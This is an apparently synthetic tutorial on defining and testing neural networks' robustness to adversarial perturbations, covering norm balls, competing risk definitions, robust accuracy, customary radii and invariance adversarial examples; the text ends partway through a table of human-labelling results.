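# Defining and testing whether a neural network's predictions stay the same under adversarial perturbation

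## What a robustness property says

A robustness property is a precise statement that a neural network's prediction on an input does not change when an adversary alters that input within stated limits. Interest in robustness properties grew after 2013, when two research groups showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could change the predictions of otherwise accurate classifiers. Whoever writes the usual one-line formula must still make several decisions, so two engineers who both call a network robust may mean different things.

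### Classifiers, true labels and distances

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in two steps. It first computes a score for every label, through layers of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions whose parameters come from training. A fixed rule then picks the label with the highest score. The example in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard also known as ISO/IEC 24029-2, is an image classifier that takes pixel intensities, computes a probability for each class (car, airplane and so on) and returns the most probable one. Writing Fᵢ(x) for the score of label i, the prediction is

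f(x) = the label i with the largest Fᵢ(x).

With only two labels, the sign of the difference between the two scores decides the label, so that single number is enough. Some authors write h instead of f for the classifier.

A network's scores vary continuously with its input, but its label can change abruptly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, points out that this happens when the input crosses a decision boundary, the set of points where the two top scores tie. Close to a boundary, a tiny change in the input can change the label while changing the scores only a little. Whether the label stays the same therefore depends on how far the input is from the nearest boundary, and in which direction.

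Theorists model the source of inputs as a data distribution D. For a driving system, D might describe the pictures that the car's camera will take, and the training and test sets are finite samples from it. Each input x has a true label c(x), the answer that an ideal judge, often a person, would give. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) defines a classifier's ordinary error, or risk, as the probability that f(x) ≠ c(x) when x comes from D. A classifier with low risk can still behave terribly on inputs that D almost never produces, and an adversary can submit exactly those inputs.

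An input that no adversary has altered is a benign input, x. The altered version, x', is its adversarial counterpart. To say that x' is close to x one needs a distance, and for inputs that are lists of numbers the distance usually comes from a norm, a measure of the length of the vector x' − x. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. All points within distance ε of x form the ball of radius ε around x:

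B(x, ε) = { x' : ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε }.

The same ε allows very different perturbations under different norms. For an image of 784 pixels, each ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an L∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary change every pixel by up to 0.1 at once. An L1 ball of the same radius limits the total absolute change across all pixels to 0.1, so the adversary can change one pixel by 0.1 or several pixels by smaller amounts.

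### The discovery of 2013

Work on the security side began with systems whose inputs come from opponents, such as spam filters and malware detectors. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues defined the attacker's task as finding the input with the lowest "malicious" score within a distance d_max of the original. They solved this optimisation problem approximately by gradient descent, repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

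Biggio and colleagues illustrated their attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack could change the grey levels of an image by up to 5,000 units in total, out of roughly 200,000 possible, and it made the classifier label a 3 as a 7. The altered digits did not look like 7s at all, according to *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library for running such attacks. Biggio and colleagues also tested a more practical case, a detector that counted keywords to identify malicious PDF files. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past the linear detector almost every time.

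Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, with changes that were hardly visible. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in the L2 norm, such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel stayed in its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard in general, so they used an approximate optimiser. It found a change that produced the wrong label for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. AlexNet also labelled a varied set of altered pictures "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

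Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of adversarial changes with random noise matters most for anyone writing a specification. One small network for handwritten digits got every digit wrong after adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.065. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of digits. A tester who had only added noise would have passed this network. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" around ordinary inputs, which random sampling rarely hits. Some of the same altered images also fooled networks trained from scratch on a disjoint set of data, so the pockets were not an accident of one training run. Theorists are still working on why this happens, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

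### The formula, part by part

The property that these adversarial examples violate is local robustness. In the form that Brau and colleagues give, a classifier f is ε-robust at x if

for all x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε, f(x') = f(x).

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) uses the same definition, with d taken from an Lp norm. It counts a classifier as robust at an input x if the classifier returns the same label for x and for every input at distance at most ε from x. Each part of this definition could have been chosen differently.

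The formula concerns a single benign input x, so someone has to decide whether it should hold for a few critical inputs, a whole test set, or every possible input. ISO/IEC 24029-2 treats local robustness, meaning robustness at individual inputs, as the usual version, with x taken from the test dataset. It warns that a guarantee at one sample does not carry over to others. The formula also does not require x to be a typical draw from D, so a careless choice of x can produce a true statement about an input that will never occur.

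The condition d(x, x') ≤ ε defines the perturbation set, which contains all the inputs an adversary may turn x into. This set depends on the choice of distance d as well as ε. Biggio and colleagues argue that the distance should reflect the effort of the manipulation, so for PDFs they counted the keywords added. The perturbation set need not be a ball. ISO/IEC gives the example of requiring that a car image keep the label "car" under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. Such a rotation leaves the car recognisable but can change individual pixels so much that a small L∞ ball would not contain the rotated image. The property must also specify which x' count as inputs. Szegedy and colleagues kept every pixel between 0 and 1; without such a restriction, the formula would cover lists of numbers that are not images.

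The words **"for all"** mean that a single x' with a different label makes the whole statement false, however rare that x' is. The noise experiment above is the reason for this strict standard. The digit network would have comfortably met a weaker one that let the prediction change on a small fraction of randomly drawn perturbations. Brau and colleagues observe that the vocabulary of attacks is convenient but that the mathematics doesn't involve intent. An x' produced by dust on a lens makes the property just as false as one chosen by an attacker.

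The equality in the formula compares one prediction with another, not with the true label. If the classifier is wrong at x, local robustness means that it keeps that wrong label throughout the ball. A program that answers "car" to everything is locally robust at every input and every radius. When reporting results, researchers therefore usually count only inputs on which the classifier is both correct and robust. One can instead compare f(x') with the true label c(x) of the original input or the true label c(x') of the perturbed one, and Diochnos and colleagues show that the three comparisons can give significantly different results for the same classifier. The equality also ignores scores, so the winning probability may fall from 0.99 to 0.51 between x and x' without violating the property.

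ISO/IEC calls this family of properties "stability" and defines it as the extent to which the output stays the same as inputs change. The formula gives a yes or no for one ε, but it can also be used to measure extent. A classifier that is robust at x for some ε is also robust there for every smaller ε, so one can ask for the largest radius at which it is robust. Every classifier is robust at ε = 0, since the ball then contains only x.

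### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy example helps to keep these distinctions concrete. It uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most familiar of the simple nonlinear functions inside neural networks. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

The toy network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, passes two combinations of them through a ReLU each, and adds up the results:

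m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5.

The network predicts class A if m(x) is positive and class B otherwise, so m serves as the score difference described earlier. At the benign input x = (1, 0), both ReLUs return 1, so m = 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the network predicts A.

Whether the network is locally robust at (1, 0) depends on the choice of distance and ε. The property is false at ε = 1 under all three norms above, because the point (0, 0) lies at distance exactly 1 from (1, 0) and has m = −0.5, so the network predicts B there. At ε = 0.5, the nearby point (0.9, 0.1) gives m = 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is still class A. This doesn't prove the property, and neither would finding a thousand more class A points, because infinitely many would remain unchecked.

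### Truth, proof and counterexamples

Once the network, the input, the distance and ε are fixed, the property is a mathematical statement, which ISO/IEC describes as "either true or false". Whether it is true is a separate question from whether anyone can prove it or has found a counterexample. People often conflate these three questions, which causes a good deal of confusion about robustness.

The property must hold for every x' in the ball, so a single x' with f(x') ≠ f(x) refutes it, and anyone can check that counterexample by running the network once. Proving the property requires an argument that covers the whole ball. Marro and Lombardi distinguish exact attacks, which find a counterexample whenever one exists, from heuristic attacks, which may miss it. An exact attack that finds no counterexample therefore proves robustness, but most attacks in use are heuristic, and their failure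 does not prove robustness.

In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, neural networks seemed much more robust than the other classifiers under a plain gradient attack. This was because the network's score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the descent stalled after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards regions full of legitimate files, many more malicious files got through. The networks were the same in both tests, so their robustness cannot have changed.

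A missing proof is not a sign that a network is weak. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable (open to proof by computation) are logically independent. A network trained on heavily distorted data may be very hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary has an exact formula, so the proof is trivial, but the distance may be tiny. When a verification tool returns "unknown", the result reflects the tool's limits on that problem, and the property is still either true or false.

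### Who asks for such properties

ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs to state a stability property and the domain on which it should hold. A draft companion standard on statistical methods from ISO/IEC (2025) defines stability as "invariant output under specified perturbations on input", so the perturbations have to be written down first. *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, sets a broader requirement for high-risk systems. Their safeguards must include, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under the product-safety laws in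 Annex I. Article 15 doesn't specify a distance, radius or test, so a provider who wants to use a robustness property to show compliance has to choose these and defend the choices.

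## Choosing what the perturbed prediction is compared with

Someone who wants right answers, and not merely steady ones, may prefer to compare the prediction at x' with a true label, either that of the original input or that of the perturbed one, instead of with the prediction at x. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by this choice. With h for the classifier and r for the radius of the ball, they define three risks, each a probability over an input x drawn from D:

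prediction-change risk = Pr[ some x' in B(x, r) has h(x') ≠ h(x) ]

corrupted-instance risk = Pr[ some x' in B(x, r) has h(x') ≠ c(x) ]

error-region risk = Pr[ some x' in B(x, r) has h(x') ≠ c(x') ]

The name "corrupted instance" is used because the classifier should recover the original input's label from a corrupted copy. The error region is the set of inputs on which h is wrong, and under the last definition the adversary succeeds by pushing x into it. Each risk has a companion measure, robustness, which is the average distance from a drawn input to the nearest x' that satisfies the condition. A good classifier has low risk and high robustness.

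*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" and error-region risk "exact in the ball". "Constant in the ball" is easy to misread as prediction change, but it also involves correctness. Because the ball contains x, if h(x') = c(x) throughout the ball, h is both constant there and correct at x.

Research communities also differ in which comparison they use. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) reports that Szegedy and colleagues, and much of the work that followed, compare h(x') with h(x), while researchers who draw on robust optimisation compare it with c(x). According to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019), measures for a single input usually rely on prediction change, and accuracy figures for a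 whole dataset rely on the original input's true label. Comparison with the true label is still in use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a nearby x' whose prediction differs from the true label of x. It also defines a targeted version, in which the adversary must obtain a particular wrong label, such as "harmless" for a malicious file. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that no definition of adversarial risk is universally agreed, which makes approaches hard to compare. A specification should therefore state explicitly what the perturbed prediction is compared with.

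### When the three comparisons agree

If the classifier is right at the benign input, so that h(x) = c(x), then the prediction-change condition h(x') ≠ h(x) and the corrupted-instance condition h(x') ≠ c(x) are equivalent for every x'.

Suppose instead that the true label does not change anywhere in the ball, so c(x') = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this "truth proximity". The conditions h(x') ≠ c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x') are then the same, so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. If both suppositions hold, all three definitions agree at x.

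Each risk is an average over D. If at least one of the assumptions fails on a fraction η of inputs, any two of the risks differ by at most η, because the definitions agree on all other inputs. For a classifier with 1% error and a perturbation set that never changes the true label, the choice of definition changes the risk by at most one percentage point. This is probably why many authors don't state which definition they use.

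When the classifier is wrong at x but the true label is constant in the ball, corrupted instance and error region both count x as a failure, since the adversary can choose x' = x. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) treats this as an adversarial perturbation of size zero. Prediction change counts a failure only if the prediction changes within the ball, so a stop sign that the network reads as a speed limit throughout the ball passes. If some small perturbation makes the network read the sign correctly, prediction change counts that correction as a successful attack. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, ask whether to call the original the adversarial example in that case and its neighbour the normal input. Their definition avoids the problem by allowing adversarial examples only around inputs that the classifier gets right.

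If the classifier is right at x but the true label changes within the ball, prediction change and corrupted instance still agree, but both can be misleading. If the prediction changes to match the true label at x', this counts as a failure under both, even though h is correct at x and x'. If the true label changes but the prediction does not, h is wrong at x', but this does not count as a failure under either.

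### Accuracy, consistency and robust accuracy

Suppose a tester has 100 labelled inputs and can determine whether the prediction for each one is stable, meaning it stays the same throughout the ball. The counts are as follows.

| Prediction at x | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The classifier's accuracy is 90%. Its consistency, the share of inputs with stable predictions, is 76%, so its prediction-change risk on this sample is 24%. Its robust accuracy is 70%, because only 70 inputs get the correct label at every point of the ball. The corrupted-instance risk is one minus the robust accuracy, or 30%.

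Most image-classification papers report robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), for instance, requires the network to predict the correct class at x and at every image in the ball. It uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ radius of 8/255, which lets the adversary shift each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

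Corrupted-instance risk splits into two parts that do not overlap:

Pr[ h(x) ≠ c(x) ] + Pr[ h(x) = c(x) and h is unstable at x ] = 10% + 20% = 30%.

The 10% is ordinary error, which occurs without an adversary. The 20% consists of correct predictions that an adversary can make wrong. The two parts are worth reporting separately because classifiers with the same robust accuracy can need different fixes. A robust accuracy of 70% could also come from a classifier that is right on every benign input but can be made wrong on 30% of them, or from one that is wrong on 30% and whose predictions never change under perturbation.

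The gap between consistency and robust accuracy in the table comes from the 6 inputs that are wrong but stable, which count only towards consistency. Every input that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards consistency, so consistency can never be lower than robust accuracy. A supplier who reports consistency under the name "robustness" would report a score six points higher here without improving the model.

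The accuracy and the consistency determine only a range for the robust accuracy. If all 24 unstable inputs were among the correct ones, the robust accuracy would be 90 − 24 = 66%. If all 10 wrong inputs were unstable, all 76 stable inputs would be correct and it would be 76%. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, prove a similar lower bound for random perturbations. If a classifier has accuracy α, and a random perturbation changes the true label with probability at most ε and the prediction with probability δ, then its accuracy on the perturbed inputs is at least α − ε − δ.

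The table gives only a lower bound of 10% on error-region risk, because the 10 wrong inputs already lie in the error region. The risk is 30% if the true label never changes within the balls. Otherwise it depends on true labels the tester has not collected.

### The constant classifier

A program that answers "car" to every input has a consistency of 100%. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%. Wang and colleagues reject prediction change as a measure of a whole network, noting that a trivial network that always makes the same incorrect prediction would satisfy it. They instead compare the perturbed prediction with the true label of the original input.

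Tibo and colleagues accept the same fact and make it a postulate of their framework. They hold that robustness is separate from accuracy, so a constant classifier should get the highest possible robustness score. Researchers had disagreed about whether robustness and accuracy conflict, which Tibo and colleagues attribute to different ideas of what robustness is meant to capture. Measuring stability alone lets researchers study how the two are related without partly settling the question by definition, as a measure that includes accuracy would.

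Both positions are sound for their purposes. A constant classifier is perfectly consistent however inaccurate it is, so consistency cannot be the only acceptance criterion, but it can still be reported alongside accuracy. A contract that says "the prediction must not change" also needs a separate accuracy clause.

Corrupted-instance risk also favours constant classifiers at large radii, so switching to it does not fully remove the problem. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, considers the extreme case in which the ball covers the whole input space. If h gives two different labels anywhere, then for any x the adversary can find an x' with h(x') ≠ c(x), so the risk is 1. A constant classifier is right on the inputs that carry its one label. With ten equally common classes, its corrupted-instance risk is 0.9, and no classifier can do better. When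 the ball covers the whole space, only the true function minimises error-region risk.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

Diochnos and colleagues measured how much the definitions can diverge on a problem simple enough for exact formulas. Inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The classifiers are monotone conjunctions, which return 1 if every bit on a fixed list is 1 and 0 otherwise.

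Suppose the true function c returns 1 exactly when bits x1 and x2 are both 1, and the learned hypothesis h returns 1 exactly when x1 to x10 are all 1. Both functions return 0 on an input whose first ten bits are 0101010101. An adversary must flip all five zeros to make h return 1, but only needs to flip x1 to make h wrong, because c then returns 1 while h still returns 0.

The averages show the same gap. Writing |h| for the number of bits on the list of h, Diochnos and colleagues prove that

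prediction-change robustness = |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|),

which for |h| = 10 is about 5.001 flips. An input has five zeros among ten bits on average, and the small extra term comes from strings in which all ten bits are 1, where one flip is needed to change the prediction. For error-region robustness they prove an upper bound of 1 + min(|h|, |c|), which is 3 here. The exact value in this example is close to 1. The adversary has to set x1 and x2 to 1, which takes one flip on average, and needs a further flip only in the 1 case in 256 where the other eight bits are all 1. Corrupted-instance robustness is about 4, because h already misclassifies almost all of the quarter of inputs with x1 = x2 = 1, and these need no flips at all.

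The figure of five flips is a very poor estimate of the distance to a wrong answer. This h has an error of about 25%, but Diochnos and colleagues found the same gap in very accurate classifiers. They ran a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, on strings of 100 bits. It starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a training example with label 1. When the true function requires 20 bits or more, examples with label 1 are so rare that the 7,232 training examples almost never include one, and the algorithm keeps its full list. The resulting hypothesis returns 0 on almost every input and is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness are both about 50 flips. Its error-region robustness is about half the number of bits in the true function, so about 10 flips for a true function of 20 bits.

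In these examples, prediction change makes a classifier look safer than it is. Gourdeau and colleagues use the parity function to show the opposite error. This function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits on its list are 1, so flipping any listed bit changes the true label. Suppose a classifier has learned this function perfectly. Its error-region risk is 0 because it is never wrong. Its corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks are both 1 at every radius of one flip or more, because the adversary can flip one listed bit of any x, and the classifier then correctly returns the new label, which differs from the original label c(x).

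Gourdeau points out that, under the uniform distribution, a constant classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of only 1/2 on the parity problem. Someone who chose between the two classifiers by this measure would reject the one that never errs. The same happens with the two-bit conjunction above. At a radius of one flip, the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of 3/4, because one flip can change its label at every setting of x1 and x2 except 00. The classifier that always returns 0 has a risk of 1/4.

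Parity is an extreme case, and in many practical tasks small perturbations don't change the true label. Gourdeau notes that classes such as "boat" and "dog" are well separated in the CIFAR-10 photographs, but that someone could easily turn certain 3s into 8s in the MNIST handwritten digits. Corrupted-instance risk is therefore a reasonable substitute for error-region risk on CIFAR-10 at small radii, and a more doubtful one on MNIST as the radius grows.

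Some definitions still compare the prediction with c(x) but do not count a failure where the true label changes. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions*, an x' counts as adversarial only if it has the same true label as x. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires the prediction to stay constant around x only as far as the best possible classifier for the distribution does, so the required radius varies from input to input. The true function in the parity example has no failures under either rule. However, both rules require the tester to know where the true label changes around x, which an ordinary test set does not show.

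### Which labels each comparison needs

Estimating prediction-change risk requires only the network and unlabelled inputs, so a manufacturer can estimate it on millions of camera frames without labelling them. It may be the only practical one of the three risks for a deployed system whose inputs nobody labels.

Corrupted-instance risk needs one label per benign input, which a normal test set already includes. Gourdeau and colleagues add that it still makes sense when there is no true function c, only pairs of inputs and labels, for example because human annotators give different labels to the same picture. One then compares h(x') with the recorded label.

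Measuring error-region risk requires the true labels of perturbed points, so Wang and colleagues consider it typically unmeasurable. A ball with a radius of two bit flips around a 100-bit string already contains 5,051 strings, and a ball of images with real-valued pixels contains infinitely many images.

Another example from Gourdeau and colleagues shows that no amount of ordinary test data can make up for the missing labels. Suppose that the first two bits are equal in every input D produces. The true label is the first bit, a classifier h returns the second bit, and the adversary may flip one bit. A classifier that returns the true label has the same accuracy (100%), prediction-change risk (1) and corrupted-instance risk (1) as h, but its error-region risk is 0, while that of h is 1. Telling the two classifiers apart requires labels for strings whose first two bits differ, which D never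 produces.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports an experiment that took the true labels of neighbouring points into account. It first measured certified robust accuracy in the usual way, as the share of test inputs with a proof of robustness, ignoring those labels. It then sampled many neighbours of each input and also required the network to classify them correctly. The figure fell from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10, from 73.78% to 41.66% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and from 84.24% to practically zero on Moons, a synthetic dataset with two crescent-shaped classes. The classes in Moons overlap, so even the best possible classifier is wrong 8.54% of the time, and with enough sampled neighbours, one of them will almost certainly carry the other label. The drop on Moons was therefore due more to the ambiguity of the data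 than to the network, and error-region risk is best kept for tasks in which each input has one definite true label.

Gourdeau and colleagues nevertheless prefer the error-region definition, because they want the adversary's power to come from making the classifier and the truth disagree. Diochnos and colleagues prefer it too, but they separate the definition from the method of estimating it, and accept the other two risks as possible approximations when c(x') is unavailable. Their approach is a good model for a specification, which can name correct answers on perturbed inputs as the aim, state the assumption that the allowed perturbations preserve the true label, and set a target for robust accuracy on labelled data.

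People can partly check the assumption by labeling the perturbed inputs on which the prediction changed, which will reveal any cases where the network was right to change it. To find cases where the prediction stayed the same but should have changed, as in the conjunction example, someone has to search deliberately for allowed perturbations that alter the true label.

### Comparing with the network's own output in training

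During training there is a separate argument for leaving the true label out of the robustness condition. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, discuss methods that translate a logical property into a penalty and add it to the ordinary training objective. The network then minimises

α · L + β · L_C,

where L measures its error on the labelled examples, L_C measures how far it violates the robustness constraint, and the weights α and β set the balance between them.

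Suppose the constraint says that the scores F(x') must stay within a distance δ of the true label, written as a vector of ideal scores. Take a training image of a 3 that the network confidently labels 8 at every point of the ball. The network is perfectly stable there, yet L_C penalises it heavily, and L penalises it for the same mistake. An engineer who raises β in order to get more stability also increases the pressure for accuracy, so the weights no longer mean what they were meant to. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with the network's current output:

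‖F(x') − F(x)‖ ≤ δ for all x' in the ball.

In the example, L_C is now zero and only L penalises the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues make an exception for a constraint that requires the score of the true class to stay above a threshold. Replacing the true class with the class the network scores highest would require picking out the highest score inside the penalty, which does not give the gradients that training needs.

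A constant classifier, which gives the same scores for every input, brings L_C to zero, so the accuracy term must have enough weight to discourage that solution during training. The final test can use a different comparison from the training objective, so a team can train a network against its own output and still accept or reject it by its robust accuracy.

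## Choosing which perturbations to allow

Prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region risk are all defined relative to a set of allowed perturbations, so that set must be chosen first. For images it is nearly always a ball, specified by a norm and a radius. Whoever chooses the ball should also check that the true label stays the same throughout it, which is harder than choosing the norm and radius.

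### What each ball permits in an image

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, making 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An L∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.031, limits the change to each number separately, whereas an L2 radius limits the changes jointly. An L2 radius of 0.5 lets the adversary change one colour value by 0.5, or all 3,072 by about 0.009, which is roughly two of the 255 brightness steps. An L1 radius of 4 lets the adversary change four colour values from 0 to 1, or every value by a third of a step. L∞ balls therefore suit faint patterns that cover the image, while L1 balls allow a few drastic changes.

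For any perturbation, the L∞ length is at most the L2 length, which is at most the L1 length. A proof of robustness for the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore covers the L2 ball of radius 8/255, but that ball is tiny. Covering the L2 ball of radius 0.5 this way would require an L∞ proof at radius 0.5, and no useful classifier can be robust at that radius.

The radius also doesn't determine how an attack distributes its changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single colour value, across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network. Caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. L1 attacks can therefore mostly succeed without the conspicuous specks they tend to produce. Requiring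 x' to lie in both an L1 ball and an L∞ ball can rule out these specks, but is unlikely to stop the attacks.

### The norm is part of the claim

A linear classifier shows how much depends on the norm. Suppose it predicts class A when the score

s(x) = 3x1 + 4x2 − 5

is positive. At x = (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the adversary has to lower it by 5 to reach the decision boundary. Under L1 the best plan is to spend the whole budget on x2, which has the larger weight. Under L2 it is to move straight against the weight vector (3, 4), whose length is 5. Under L∞ the adversary can lower both coordinates by the full ε.

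| Norm | Largest drop in score at radius ε | Distance to the boundary | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4ε | 5/4 = 1.25 | (2, −0.25) |
| L2 | 5ε | 5/5 = 1 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| L∞ | 7ε | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (1.29, 0.29) |

At ε = 0.9 this classifier is locally robust at x under L1 and L2 but not under L∞, so a claim of robustness at radius 0.9 is incomplete unless it names the norm. The difference between norms grows with the number of inputs. If a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, all equal to 1, a perturbation of radius ε can lower its score by ε under L1, by about 55ε under L2 and by 3,072ε under L∞ (as long as no colour value leaves its valid range). Radii under different norms are not comparable without a conversion of this kind.

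### Where the customary radii come from

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on adversarially perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. They allowed perturbations within an L∞ radius of 0.3 for MNIST digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They wanted the perturbation set to capture perceptual similarity, and used the L∞ ball because other researchers had recently studied it as a natural choice. They called broader notions of similarity an important direction for future research.

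These values became conventions. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, defined standard tasks in the L∞ and L2 norms so that results could be compared. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes L∞ at 8/255 as the most common case for CIFAR. The radius is less settled for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Many evaluations use 4/255, but *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences, uses 8/255 and calls it standard. A supplier who promises robustness "at the standard radius" on ImageNet could therefore mean 4/255 or 8/255.

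The requirement is impossible to meet when the radius is too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. A constant classifier then has the lowest possible corrupted-instance risk, just as it does when the ball covers the whole input space. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, but only because its attack was weak.

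The radius limits the distance from the original x, but attack software can mistakenly measure that distance from another point. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack that appeared to reduce a defence's accuracy to near zero. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output instead of from x. Each round stayed within 8/255 of its starting point, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attack's developers confirmed the mistake. A tester can catch such errors by computing the distance ‖x' − x‖ from the original x to every reported counterexample x'.

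### When distance and meaning disagree

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what happens when the true label changes within the ball. They start from an input x that the classifier f gets right and distinguish two kinds of nearby x', both with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε:

- A **sensitivity adversarial example** has f(x') ≠ f(x). This is the familiar kind, which local robustness rules out.
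- An **invariance adversarial example** has f(x') = f(x) although c(x') ≠ c(x). The meaning has changed and the prediction has not. The definition excludes inputs that people cannot label at all.

Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different true label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : x + δ has a true label other than c(x) }.

Again, inputs that nobody can label don't count. Let x2 be the nearest input to x with a different label, at distance ε*(x). If distance doesn't track meaning around x, some input x1 is further from x than x2 is but has the same label as x. With a radius below ε*(x), the property places no requirement on x1, so the classifier may, but need not, mislabel x1 because of a change that doesn't affect the correct label. With a radius of ε*(x) or more, x2 lies in the ball, so a classifier that satisfies the property must wrongly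 give x2 the same label as x.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate a limitation of L2 distance with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the picture by an L2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same L2 length is imperceptible. Any L2 radius that includes the noisy image also includes the pineapple image, so a classifier whose prediction must stay the same within that radius has to give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch.

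Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. A distance is aligned if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Given an aligned distance, one can store a single labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest one. This is always correct because the stored example of the input's own class is closer than all the others. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance as 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

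The lemma rules out defining the perfect perturbation set first and then training a classifier to respect it, because anyone who had the set would already have the classifier. Approximations can still be useful. A specification can use a set that contains only label-preserving changes but misses many of them, such as a sufficiently small ball. Finding out how small the ball must be requires people's judgements of perturbed inputs.

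### A certified classifier that people disagree with

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved robustness at large radii. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported that robust MNIST networks were less likely than ordinary ones to change their predictions when a perturbation changed which digit an image showed.

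Their automated method took a test digit and looked for a similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then made the test digit as close to this target as the L∞ radius allowed. They made 100 such images at each radius. One of the researchers also tried to turn each of 50 random test digits into a different digit by hand, using an image editor that enforced the radius.

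Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. The labellers were almost unanimous on the unaltered digits, so any disagreement about the altered ones was not due to carelessness.

| L∞ radius | Success of automated alterations | Success of hand-made alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
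| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

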